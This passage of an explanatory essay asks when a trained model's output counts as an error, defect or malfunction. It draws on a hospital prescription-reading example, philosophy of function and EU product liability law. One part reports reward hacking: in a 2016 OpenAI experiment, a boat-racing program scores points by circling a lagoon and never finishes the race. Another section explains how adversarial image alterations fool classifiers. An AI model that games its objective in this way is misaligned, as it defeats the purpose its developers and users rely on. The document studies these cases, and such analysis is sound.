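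Learning theory treats labelling mistakes the same way as real unpredictability. Both can give an input conflicting labels, and both raise the Bayes error. The difference matters when people judge the maker, because labellers can check their work. Some of the error that a maker calls irreducible may be labelling mistakes that somebody could have corrected.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model misclassify it. In a famous case, a tiny change to a photograph of a panda made a model label it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. Researchers used to see such results mainly as aberrations, caused by chance patterns in the training data or by the huge number of possible images.

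Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued instead that models rely on real patterns that people cannot see. The paper defines a feature as a number computed from an image, such as a measure of how furry the animal looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to each image. Training only for accuracy rewards any useful feature, robust or not.

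They tested this idea on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They assigned each training image a new class, altered it slightly so that an existing model placed it in that class, and changed its label to match. A picture that anyone would recognise as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new model on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

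With the new classes assigned at random, the model classified 63.3 percent of the ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 95.3 percent for a normally trained model and about 10 percent for guessing. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible shapes consistently indicated the wrong answer. The model still reached 43.7 percent. It could hardly have learned this from the visible content, so the tiny alterations must have carried information about the classes.

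If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a model that misclassifies an adversarial example is using the kind of pattern its training rewarded. They conclude that adversarial examples are a "human" phenomenon, since people decide which changes to an image should not matter. They still describe the model's outputs on these examples as "erroneous predictions".

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner doubts that a useful pattern must be a real property of the things in the picture. A lens flare helps show where the light is coming from, but it is partly a product of the lens. Buckner calls such patterns artifacts and suggests that some of the features Ilyas and colleagues found may be artifacts. He thinks that what counts as an artifact depends on one's purpose. The director J. J. Abrams wanted the lens flares in his first *Star Trek* film,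 but a viewer who mistook one for a phaser beam would have misread the scene.

Buckner also argues that adversarial examples usually have no ground truth, because somebody made them only to produce disagreement between people and models. This is plausible for an image a program generated from scratch, but less plausible for an altered photograph of a panda. It does not apply to another of his examples, a stop sign with stickers that a recognition system classifies as a yield sign, because drivers still have to stop there. The prescription also has a ground truth, because the doctor meant 7 regardless of what patterns the model found in the image.

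Later studies suggest that the explanation of Ilyas and colleagues is incomplete. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the non-robust features with four training methods, three of which did not use labels. With the least favourable method, models trained on these features from CIFAR-10 kept about 31 percent of the accuracy they reached with ordinary images, compared with 79 percent for robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts for one kind of training, which makes them similar to the snow behind the wolves.

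Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples at least partly to the way networks store information. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features overlap, and an attacker can combine many small overlaps into one large effect. They found that increasing the overlap in small artificial networks generally made the networks easier to fool, and that training the networks to resist attacks reduced the overlap. They note that researchers still have no agreed explanation of adversarial examples.

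Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiment and obtained accuracies of 62.0 and 33.4 percent. But they also found a different kind of adversarial example. They compared each attacked model with four others they had trained in the same way from different random starting points. If an alteration hardly affected the other four, they called the example an "adversarial bug", meaning a blind spot of one model. These bugs were common with very small alterations and almost disappeared with larger ones.

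Adversarial bugs complicate Floridi and colleagues' argument that no copy of a program can be worse than the others. Every copy of one trained model has the same blind spots, but one could also treat the training procedure as the type and each model it produces as a token. One token can then misclassify an image that the others classify correctly, so the shared design does not fully explain the error. The models might have almost the same accuracy on ordinary images, in which case an overall accuracy rate would not reveal the difference.

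### Why an average does not settle a single case

The hospital's patient received one order, and it was wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that a patient cares more about how reliable a medical test is in her own case than about its average reliability. They distinguish a guarantee that holds across all inputs taken together from one that holds for each input.

A single output is either right or wrong, so supporters of the accuracy view could reply that it has no rate. They can still measure rates for smaller groups of inputs. The hospital's model might be right about 99.9 percent of all digits, 98 percent of sevens and none of the sevens in the doctor's style. The accuracy view includes no rule for choosing among these figures.

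One could keep choosing smaller groups until only the disputed order was left, so the choice needs a limit. A reasonable one is to consider only groups that somebody could have identified before the model gave its answer. The maker had already identified sevens written in the doctor's style as a group that its model misreads. The accuracy view is therefore a better defence for errors that nobody can predict individually than for a flaw like this one.

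Buda and colleagues point out that equally accurate models can also contradict each other about a particular case. One transcription model might misread this doctor's sevens, while another with the same overall accuracy misreads a colleague's fours. The hospital has no reason to prefer either model based on accuracy, but its choice affects which patients receive the wrong dose.

Another objection is that an acceptable rate is a standard somebody chose. Suppose that, before the factory has its sensor, each unexpected breakage costs £1,000 and each needless replacement costs £100. If the factory predicts "will not break" for all 100 parts, it pays £30,000 for breakages. If it predicts "will break" and replaces them all, it spends £7,000 on needless replacements. The second rule costs less, even though it is wrong for 70 parts and the first is wrong for only 30. Whether a model fits the problem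 therefore depends on which errors matter most to its users, and an accuracy rate does not measure that.

Buda and colleagues raise a similar difficulty. Someone has to choose a reference, and decide how close to it a learned system's outputs must be, before the system can be called correct. In their face-recognition example, the label "female" fits the training data better than the true label, "male", so which label counts as an error depends on whether the reference is the training data or the truth.

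People can have good reasons for accepting a particular error rate. A hospital might accept one wrong dose in ten thousand from a model because its typists make more mistakes than that. But a maker that sets the acceptable rate after testing its own model can choose one the model already meets. So when a company cites an acceptable error rate to deflect blame, it matters who chose that rate.

The order for 1 mg is a prediction error, because the doctor prescribed 7 mg, but that error alone does not show that the model is defective. If the model had misread one badly smudged digit and otherwise stayed within an error rate that the hospital had accepted, the hospital would have little reason to complain about the model. But the maker knows that this model misreads a particular style of 7. If a pharmacist can read that style from the same image, the misreading is not part of the Bayes error,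 and more training examples of such sevens would probably correct it. The model is therefore defective for prescriptions with this style of 7, even if it is accurate enough for the rest.

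## The view that error is measured against what the system is for

On this view, a system makes an error when it fails to do what it is for. If a hospital buys a transcription model to copy prescriptions, the model makes an error whenever it copies one incorrectly, regardless of whether it followed its design or how often it is right. It is difficult to say what gives a system its purpose, because nobody can find the purpose by examining the machinery.

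Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, uses the example of a coin detector in an American drinks machine. When a customer inserts a quarter (a 25-cent coin), the detector enters a state that makes the machine accept it. Some slugs (worthless metal discs) put the detector into the same state. The laws of physics make it accept these slugs as regularly as it accepts quarters, so a person who knew enough about the detector could predict which slugs it would accept. The engineers may leave this flaw alone, since a better detector could cost more than the losses from slugs. Dennett still counts accepting a slug as a mistake, because the people who build, own and use the detector want it to pick out quarters.

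Suppose somebody then installs the detector in Panama. Standard vending machines cannot distinguish US quarters from the quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck both from the same stock. Nothing inside the detector has changed, but accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake, the reverse of what was true in the United States.

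Dennett also considers the first Panamanian coin the detector accepts. If the local drinks company chose the detector because it could recognise quarter-balboas, he thinks it identifies that coin correctly. If the detector arrived by accident, he thinks its first acceptance means nothing, and it acquires a new function only when someone notices that it is useful and starts using it. His opponents, such as Jerry Fodor and John Searle, could accept all this because they agreed that a machine's states have only the meaning that people give them. They objected when Dennett applied the same reasoning to human thoughts.

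Something similar could happen to the hospital's model, except that the meaning of the handwriting would change while the purpose stayed the same. In some countries, people write a 1 with a long upstroke that makes it look like a 7. If a hospital there used the model, it might correctly read such a mark as a 1. The image, parameters and output could all be the same as in the disputed case, yet only the disputed order would be wrong. The mechanism alone therefore cannot make that order wrong.

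### What complete knowledge of a mechanism leaves out

Saul Kripke argued for a more general conclusion in a long footnote to his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, and expanded on it in lectures in 1984. He was arguing against functionalism, which in one version compares mental states to the states of a computer program. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs the argument from a transcript of one of the lectures.

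No physical machine can give the right product for every pair of numbers, because its storage is limited and it eventually breaks down. Burgess defines a rival function, "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below some N and zero otherwise. If N is larger than any number a multiplying machine will ever receive, the machine's answers fit multiplication and nultiplication equally well. We can't settle which function it computes by saying that it would always give the product if it never malfunctioned. A machine malfunctions when it does not do what it is supposed to do, so this answer assumes that we already know which function it is supposed to compute. If we went by its behaviour alone, every breakdown would be correct by definition, because some function fits whatever the machine does.

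A machine therefore malfunctions only in relation to a program that somebody takes it to be running, and malfunctioning is not a physical property like weight or temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* similarly describes a program as having a bug if it departs from its specification. People seldom notice this dependence because most machines have makers who meant them to do something. If a calculator fell from the sky, we could study its circuits for years without learning whether its odd answers were mistakes.

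Elsewhere in the book, Kripke makes a related point about people, as part of a problem he finds in Wittgenstein. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the example of someone who answers "10" to 6 + 5, "11" to 6 + 6 and "12" to 6 + 7. She seems to be adding badly, but if the answers she tends to give determine what she means by "plus", she is correctly performing a different operation. A theory that defines meaning this way cannot recognise systematic errors, such as the misread 7. Anyone who infers the model's job from its behaviour must say that the job includes reading sevens in this style as ones.

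An engineer who knew every parameter of the hospital's model could work out its answer to any image. Given a scan of the prescription, she could predict the order for 1 mg. But to know that the order was wrong, she would also need to know that the mark stood for 7 and that the model was supposed to report what the mark stood for. Explaining the mechanism would not show that the order was right, either. The maker's explanation that the model read the 7 as a 1 because its training set contained few such sevens tells us how the output came about. The same explanation would be true in the country where the mark meant 1 and the output was correct.

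Philosophers have tried to answer Kripke in several ways. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* defends the usual explanation of how physical systems compute functions, arguing that it avoids his criticism without circularity. Whether a physical change is damage depends on what the object is for, which is a problem for another possible answer, that breakdowns are physical events. A mechanic can see that a gear has lost a tooth without knowing what the machine is for, but new boots also change shape with wear, and people usually consider this an improvement. A design flaw also need not involve a change. The hospital's model, for example, has misread that style of 7 ever since its makers finished training it.

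The best reply is probably that a machine computes the simplest function that roughly fits its behaviour. Multiplication is simpler than nultiplication, so a machine whose answers fit both is multiplying. Kripke objected that nobody had worked out the right measure of simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpreting. Followers of the philosopher David Lewis hold that nature has its own divisions, which could settle the matter without a human measure. Burgess writes that he can respond to this only with disbelief.

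Even if the reply succeeds, it does not help the maker much. "Copies digits, with some misreadings" is a far simpler description of the hospital's model than a list of every style it gets wrong, so under the simplest function the misread 7 would probably still count as a mistake. The reply also leaves open whether a machine should compute the function it computes. In Floridi and colleagues' example, the finished program clearly adds, but its programmer wanted one that multiplies.

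### What gives a thing its function

Burgess points out that "function" can mean either what a thing does or what it is for. The Jarvik artificial heart is for circulating blood because its inventor designed it to do that. A natural heart also circulates blood, but Burgess thinks that if evolution alone produced it, we cannot say it is for circulating blood, since nobody intended it to do so.

Many philosophers of biology disagree. In his 1973 article *Functions*, Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and make a beating sound, but animals have them because they pump. Ruth Millikan developed a historical theory in which a heart's function is whatever earlier hearts did that helped animals survive and reproduce. Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Malfunction Defended*, explains why historical theories appeal to philosophers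 who want to account for error. A heart's history does not change when the heart stops working, so a heart that cannot pump is still supposed to pump. On Millikan's theory, a thing can also have a function it rarely performs. Few sperm fertilise an egg, although that is their function.

On a more obvious account, a manufactured thing's function is whatever its maker intended. The account explains how a newly invented device can have a function before anyone has copied or used it. But makers do not control what happens to their products later. If the coin detector's maker never thought of quarter-balboas, the account cannot explain why accepting one in Panama is correct.

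Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas connect function to a use plan, a series of actions in which someone uses an object to reach a goal. The plan for an electric screwdriver might be to fit a bit, press it into a screw and pull the trigger. Turning screws is the screwdriver's function relative to this plan if people have good reason to believe that it can turn them and that this helps the plan succeed. The designers must also have chosen the screwdriver for this capacity and communicated the plan to others. Someone who opens a paint tin with the screwdriver is following a different plan, and if the shaft bends, she can hardly say that the screwdriver malfunctioned. Users can also develop plans and teach them to others, so they can give an object a function just as makers can.

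### Whether something that never worked can malfunction

Davies (2000), in *Malfunctions*, argues that a history of selection cannot explain malfunction. Sullivan-Bissett illustrates Davies's argument with the peppered moth. In the nineteenth century, factory soot darkened tree trunks near Manchester, so birds could see pale moths more easily, and dark moths spread. Wing colour is a broad type that includes every variant, while dark wings are the narrower type that selection favoured.

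Davies argues that a selected function can belong only to the narrower type, because only its members have the property that selection favoured. A pale wing falls outside the dark type, so it cannot be a defective member of it. By the same reasoning, a heart that cannot pump does not belong to the type that selection favoured, so it has no function that it could fail to perform. If functions belonged to the broad type, variants that selection never favoured would have them too. Floridi and colleagues argue similarly about software, comparing each copy of a program with a type that already includes the program's flaws.

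Sullivan-Bissett reports Maarten Franssen's reply that selection does not require every ancestor to succeed. If hearts helped animals on average, the type can include some hearts that did not work. She adds that Davies's argument applies at most to things that were defective from the start. A heart that used to pump belonged to the favoured type, and she finds no argument in Davies for removing it from the type when disease stops it.

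For inborn defects, she proposes that something counts as a heart only if it has the right ancestry and a physical structure close enough to that of earlier working hearts. Her example is Holt-Oram syndrome, in which mutations in a single gene cause heart defects, most often in the wall between the left and right sides. Such an organ still pumps, though less effectively, and its development departed only slightly from the usual course, so it counts as a malfunctioning heart. A shapeless lump of tissue is not a heart, so it cannot malfunction as one.

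Sullivan-Bissett admits that "close enough" is vague in the abstract, and she does not try to answer Davies's wider claim that philosophers should abandon the idea of natural malfunction. Still, her reply is relevant to design flaws, because they resemble inborn defects. The hospital's model could never read this style of 7. If that meant it was not supposed to read such sevens, no design flaw could cause a malfunction. Davies's objection is easier to answer for manufactured things, because makers and users can assign a function to something that does not work, such as an umbrella that has never opened.

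Millikan later came to think that true malfunction is very rare. In her view, things usually fail to perform their functions because conditions differ from those in which their ancestors succeeded. One could similarly say that the hospital's model did not malfunction but was given handwriting unlike most of its training examples. That would describe the problem differently, but the model would still have failed to do what it was for.

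### The frog and the pellet

A frog snaps at flies, but it may also swallow a lead pellet that somebody throws to it. This looks like a mistake. Dennett points out that where the mistake lies depends on how one interprets the signal from the frog's eye to its brain. If the signal means "fly", it was false. If it means "small dark moving thing", it was true, and any error occurred later, when the brain turned the signal into a decision to eat. One can also keep adding to the interpretation, as in "fly or pellet or moving spot", until it includes everything that triggers the signal, in which case the signal can never be false.

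The frog's history does not clearly show which function is the right one. Its ancestors survived because they caught food, and they caught it by snapping at small dark moving things, which were mostly insects. Both "detect food" and "detect small dark moving things" fit this history. Dennett thinks that when more than one interpretation of a function has good support, no further fact makes one of them right.

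However, he does not think all interpretations are equally good. Many animals, from fish to humans, have visual circuits that respond to patterns with left-right symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that before people built churches and bridges, almost the only thing with this symmetry was another animal facing the viewer. Calling the circuit a symmetry detector is accurate but leaves out why so many animals have one. If the circuit is for noticing that another animal is looking, a response to any other symmetrical object is a false alarm. These false alarms are tolerable because the circuit is fast and finds predators that are fairly well hidden.

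### Training objective, stated purpose and actual use

The function of a trained model could be its training objective, its maker's stated purpose or its buyer's use of it. These can differ greatly. For example, a language model may be trained to predict the next word while its users want true answers.

A theory that bases function on a history of selection can support any of the three answers, depending on which selection one counts. Training keeps the parameter changes that lower the loss, much as evolution keeps traits that help animals reproduce, so counting this selection favours the training objective. But people continue to select after training ends. A maker may train several models and release the one that copies prescriptions best, and the hospital may then choose that product over its competitors for the same reason. Dennett's Panamanian company gave the coin detector a function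 by making this kind of choice.

Fred Dretske, another philosopher in Dennett's debate, hoped that learning could give an internal state one definite meaning. On his account, an animal could misrepresent things once it had finished learning. Fodor objected that the end of learning is arbitrary. Many trained models do have a definite end to learning, because engineers stop training, fix the parameters and release the model. But this does not remove the frog's problem. If the training set contained no sevens in the doctor's style, its examples would fit "read the digit" and "read the digit unless it is a 7 in this style" equally well.

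An experiment that OpenAI described in 2016 shows how far an objective can diverge from a purpose. The researchers trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. They used the score as the objective because they assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and steered the boat in circles to hit them repeatedly, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but its average score was about 20 percent higher than human players' scores.

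The program did very well by the training objective but failed at what the researchers wanted it to do. They concluded that they had chosen a faulty objective, which suggests that their purpose had priority over it. *Computational Intention*, a paper on the philosophy of computer science, calls this the direction of governance. When a specification and a program disagree, which one is wrong depends on which one people intend to govern the other. After watching the boat go in circles and burn, the researchers still wanted a program that could race. They had chosen the objective as a means to that end, so the objective needed changing.

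Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, use a related distinction from the philosophy of technology between effect function and purpose function. An electric screwdriver's effect function is to turn screws, and its purpose function might be to hang a painting. A learned model's effect function is usually to predict or classify something. They argue that a model can do this well and still be unable to serve its purpose.

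One example is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It ranked patients with asthma as low-risk because such patients in its data had received aggressive treatment in intensive care, which lowered their risk. Triage, the process of deciding who needs care most urgently, requires an estimate of the risk patients would face without that treatment. If a hospital had used the model to send asthmatic patients home, they would have lost the care that made their risk low.

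A prediction from this model could therefore be correct as a forecast under existing care but wrong as a guide to triage. Neither more data of the same kind nor greater accuracy would have solved the problem. The study recommended a simpler model that people could understand. Ratti and Zuchowski think the better lesson is that the makers should have documented what the data measured, which could have shown that the model was unsuitable for triage.

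A 2020 study reported microbial signatures in 32 types of cancer. Its model appeared to detect cancer from these signatures with 95 to 100 percent accuracy, but a later study invalidated the results. The original researchers had treated DNA sequences as microbial if they did not match a reference human genome, but tumour DNA can fail to match because it contains many mutations. The microbial databases they used also contained mislabelled human DNA. Some of the microbes that the model identified were known only from extreme environments where no humans live.

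Ratti and Zuchowski say this model's purpose is to help explain how cancer develops. It could not do that if the signatures were not real, however many samples it classified correctly. Buda and colleagues would probably find errors of justification even among its correct answers.

A stated purpose can also be a poor standard. Ratti and Zuchowski mention systems for detecting criminality from photographs of faces, an aim that established theories of crime do not support. Such a system fails when measured against its stated purpose, but improving its score would not help, because the photographs do not contain enough information for the task its makers chose.

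### When the maker and the hospital disagree about the purpose

The maker sold its transcription model for copying prescriptions, and the hospital bought it for that. Given that purpose, the order for 1 mg is an error. The maker's knowledge of the flaw does not change this, just as the engineers' knowledge of slugs made no difference in the case of the drinks machine. This alone does not make the model a bad product, because people still have to decide how many errors they will accept. The owner of a drinks machine may reasonably tolerate a few slugs, and a hospital some misreadings, though a wrong dose can do far more harm than a stolen drink.

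The maker could dispute the purpose by saying that the model was only meant to produce drafts for a pharmacist to check. If it had told the hospital this, and the hospital sent orders to the wards unchecked, the hospital was following its own use plan, which helps explain why the wrong dose reached the patient. The 1 is still a mistake, because even a draft is supposed to show the dose that the doctor wrote.

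Suppose instead that the maker designed and sold the model for printed prescriptions, and the hospital used it on handwritten ones. The model failed at the hospital's purpose, because the hospital had chosen it to read handwriting, as the Panamanian company chose the coin detector to recognise quarter-balboas. It did not fail at the maker's purpose, which did not include reading handwriting. Both judgements can be true because they refer to different purposes. The order is incorrect whichever purpose is used, because the hospital needed a copy of the doctor's dose and did not get one. But if the hospital alone decided to use the model on handwriting, it has little reason to call the maker's product defective, although the law has its own tests of intended use.

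The maker's argument is much weaker if it says the model was for copying all handwritten prescriptions except those with this style of 7. One could add an exception for every misreading, as one can add pellets and moving spots to the meaning of the frog's signal, until the model could never be wrong. A purpose should help explain why people made, sold or bought a thing. The wish to copy prescriptions explains why the company built this model and why the hospital paid for it. Neither wanted certain sevens to come out as ones. If the training set contained even a few sevens in this style with the label "7", the maker had also recorded the answer it wanted.

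## The view that failure is measured against what the public may expect

According to the fourth view, a product fails when it is less safe than the public may expect. Its supporters argue that the design cannot set the standard, because a product can harm people who had no say in how it works. The patient in the hospital's case did not choose the model's design, its purpose or the error rate that the hospital would accept, and she may not even have known that software had read her prescription.

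Judges developed this reasoning for physical goods. In 1944, the Supreme Court of California decided the case of Gladys Escola, a waitress who was putting Coca-Cola bottles into a refrigerator when one exploded in her hand. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with his colleagues that she should win, but he argued that manufacturers should pay for such injuries even when nobody can prove carelessness. An injury can ruin the person who suffers it, but a manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost over all its customers.

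European lawmakers gave a similar reason when they replaced the European Union's product liability law in 2024. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), describe liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. Under either argument, a court can find that a product failed and make the company pay without deciding whether anyone behaved badly.

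### Kinds of defect in American law

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out three kinds of product defect in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which many US courts follow. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does, even if the company took all possible care. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A product can also be defective because the seller left out reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced the risk.

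Only the test for manufacturing defects compares a product with its own design. It resembles Floridi and colleagues' comparison of a token with its type, so an intact copy of a program would always pass it. American law also recognises design defects, so if every copy behaves in the same way, every copy may be defective. If the law recognised only manufacturing defects, a software company could defend itself by showing that all its copies behaved alike.

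A learned model could have something close to a manufacturing defect. If the maker trained a separate model for each hospital, and one had a blind spot that the others lacked, as happened in Crawford and colleagues' experiment, that model would be rather like the cracked bottle. But the maker in this case sold every customer the same flawed model, so under American law the patient would probably have to argue that the design was defective.

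She would then need to describe a reasonable alternative. She could propose a model trained on more sevens written in the doctor's style. The court would have to consider whether this created new dangers, since the retrained model might read some ones as sevens, and a sevenfold overdose could be worse than the underdose she received. She could also propose a model that passes doubtful digits to a pharmacist, which would take staff time but is unlikely to cause overdoses. This search for an avoidable danger resembles Floridi and colleagues' test for misfunctioning types.

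### The safety that people are entitled to expect

US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. According to the recitals, the definition covers AI systems, whether they run on the user's device or over the internet. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

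Information is not a product under the directive. In 2021, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an Austrian newspaper's health column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the inaccurate advice was not part of the physical paper. A printed table that gives a dose of 1 mg instead of 7 mg would presumably not create liability under the directive either. A program that misreads a prescription is different, because the directive's recitals describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". Courts may find it hard to separate software from information when a program's only output is text.

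Under Article 7, a product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that the law requires. According to the recitals, the relevant expectations are those of the public at large, not those of a particular buyer or patient. The recitals also distinguish safety from fitness for use. The captioning system that reported a blender on a cake was wrong but endangered nobody, so the error would not make it defective in this sense. The camera that took good pictures but could burn its user would very likely be defective.

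Article 7 of the European Union's directive requires courts to consider all the circumstances, including how the company presents the product, how people can reasonably be expected to use it, what its intended users need, which other products they will connect to it and any recall of the product. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, courts must also consider its failure to do so.

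The reference to foreseeable use limits how far a company can rely on its own account of what a product is for. Suppose again that the maker designed its model for printed prescriptions. If it could reasonably foresee that hospitals would also use the model on handwritten ones, a court would take that use into account.

Courts must also consider how any ability to learn after the sale affects the product. According to the European Union's recitals, people may legitimately expect companies to design software to prevent hazardous behaviour. A company that builds a product able to develop unexpected behaviour therefore remains liable for the harm this causes, and could not defend itself by saying that it designed the product to learn and the product learned something dangerous.

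The hospital's model does not learn after the sale, but its manufacturer may still be able to update it. If it can, the directive treats the model as still within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It cannot do so if the defect came from software within its control or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

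The European test gives less weight than the American one to comparisons with other designs. Under Article 7, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The patient could not win just by showing that a competitor's model reads the doctor's sevens correctly, although this would help her argue that people may expect a transcription model to read them.

### Proof, damage and defects that nobody could have discovered

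The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. This could be very difficult with a learned model, because the company holds the training data, the test results and the expertise. Article 10 of the European Union's directive therefore requires courts to presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle, like the one that injured Escola.

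A further presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after the company has disclosed its evidence. The claimant then has to show only that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of the damage. The recitals list machine learning as one source of such complexity, and a claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show this difficulty. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

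These rules could help the patient even though everyone agrees about how the model misread the 7. She might struggle to prove that the low dose, and not the illness, made her worse. If she has proved the defect, and her damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must presume that the defect caused it unless the maker proves otherwise.

The directive covers death, personal injury and medically recognised harm to mental health. It also covers loss of data not used professionally and damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work. Only natural persons can claim, so the hospital would have to rely on its contract or other law to recover its own losses, and Knight Capital's trading loss would also fall outside the directive. If such a law had existed in 2007, players who paid to repair computers disabled by the EVE Online upgrade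 might have had a claim for their lost file.

The directive does not provide compensation for purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination on their own. A recruitment model that rejects applicants because of their sex could therefore break the law and cause serious harm without giving them a claim under the directive. Other laws may give them one. EU lawmakers disagree about new rules on AI liability, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

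Article 11 gives companies a defence, known as the development risk defence, if "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The European Union's recitals refer to the most advanced knowledge accessible, not to what the company knew. A company that skipped its tests could not rely on ignorance if other researchers had the means to find the flaw. The maker of the hospital's model cannot use this defence, because it had already discovered that the model misreads this style of 7.

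A harder case is a danger that people know about in general but cannot find in a particular product. In 2001, the English High Court heard claims from people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but at first had no test to show which bags did. The judge, applying the older European directive, held that the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood. He also held that the defence covers only unknown risks, so it did not protect the blood authorities once the general danger was known.

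This reasoning counts against the accuracy view when applied to learned models. A company knows that its model will make some mistakes, even if it cannot predict which, so it could be liable for a harmful mistake that no rule would have avoided. Later English judges have been more sympathetic to manufacturers. In 2016, in *Wilkes v DePuy*, a case about a fractured artificial hip, the judge held that courts may consider whether a company could have avoided a risk, and at what cost, when they decide how much safety people are entitled to expect. The Bayes error might then matter, but it would not help the hospital's supplier if more training examples, or a check by a pharmacist, would have prevented the misreading.

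A patient's rights also depend on where she lives, because an EU directive does not apply directly between a patient and a company. Each member state has to write this one into national law by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey made within four months of the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress.

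Germany's parliament has since passed its law, in October, and it takes effect on 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). As of 4 December, Austria's government had published a draft but had not yet put a bill before parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). If a state misses the deadline, injured people there may have to rely on its older law for a time. Products that went on the market before 9 December also remain under the older rules, and lawyers disputed whether those rules covered software.

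States can deny companies the development risk defence. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, list nine states that have decided to keep the defence, including Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft leaves it out.

### Malfunctions and hazards with nothing broken

The European Union directive does not define "malfunction". Under its recitals, nobody should have to prove a defect when the circumstances leave no dispute that one exists. This suggests that a court could recognise an obvious malfunction from what happened, without studying the design. If the word meant a departure from the design, the presumption about obvious malfunctions could hardly ever help someone injured by software.

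Other official definitions cover more than departures from the design. US rules on reporting problems with medical devices, in section 803.3 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, define a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The specifications include every claim on the label, so a device that works exactly as its engineers built it can still malfunction if it doesn't do what the label says. The EU's AI Act, in Article 3, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to certain kinds of harm, such as death or serious damage to health. The definition covers incidents as well as malfunctions, so an event can qualify without a malfunction. If the hospital's model were a medical device whose label said it copied handwritten prescriptions accurately,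 the misread 7 would probably be a malfunction under the American rule, while under the AI Act the seriousness of the harm would matter more than the label.

Car engineers have dealt with the same problem by writing two standards. ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization first published in 2011, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. A typical example is a short circuit that sets off an airbag on a motorway. Engineers use the standard to work out how dangerous each malfunction would be and to add safeguards to match.

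That approach misses dangers from systems that work as their engineers specified. An automatic braking system might mistake a metal sign above the road for an obstacle and stop the car, even though its radar has no fault. Engineers wrote ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", to address these dangers. It became a full standard in 2022 and covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, where either the specification leaves out a situation that the vehicle will meet or the technology cannot perform well enough in it. A triggering condition, such as the overhead sign, turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour.

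Under ISO 21448, a car that behaves as specified is not necessarily safe. The standard classifies the situations a vehicle may meet by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers try to reduce the known hazardous situations by changing the design or restricting where the vehicle operates. They also use simulations and road tests to find unknown ones, which they then try to reduce as well.

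The two standards give some support to reserving the word "malfunction" for departures from what the designers intended, since engineers found it useful to treat other hazards separately. But neither implies that one of these other hazards is acceptable because nothing has malfunctioned.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test an automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, ruled out the car's mechanical condition as a factor in its November 2019 report on the crash.

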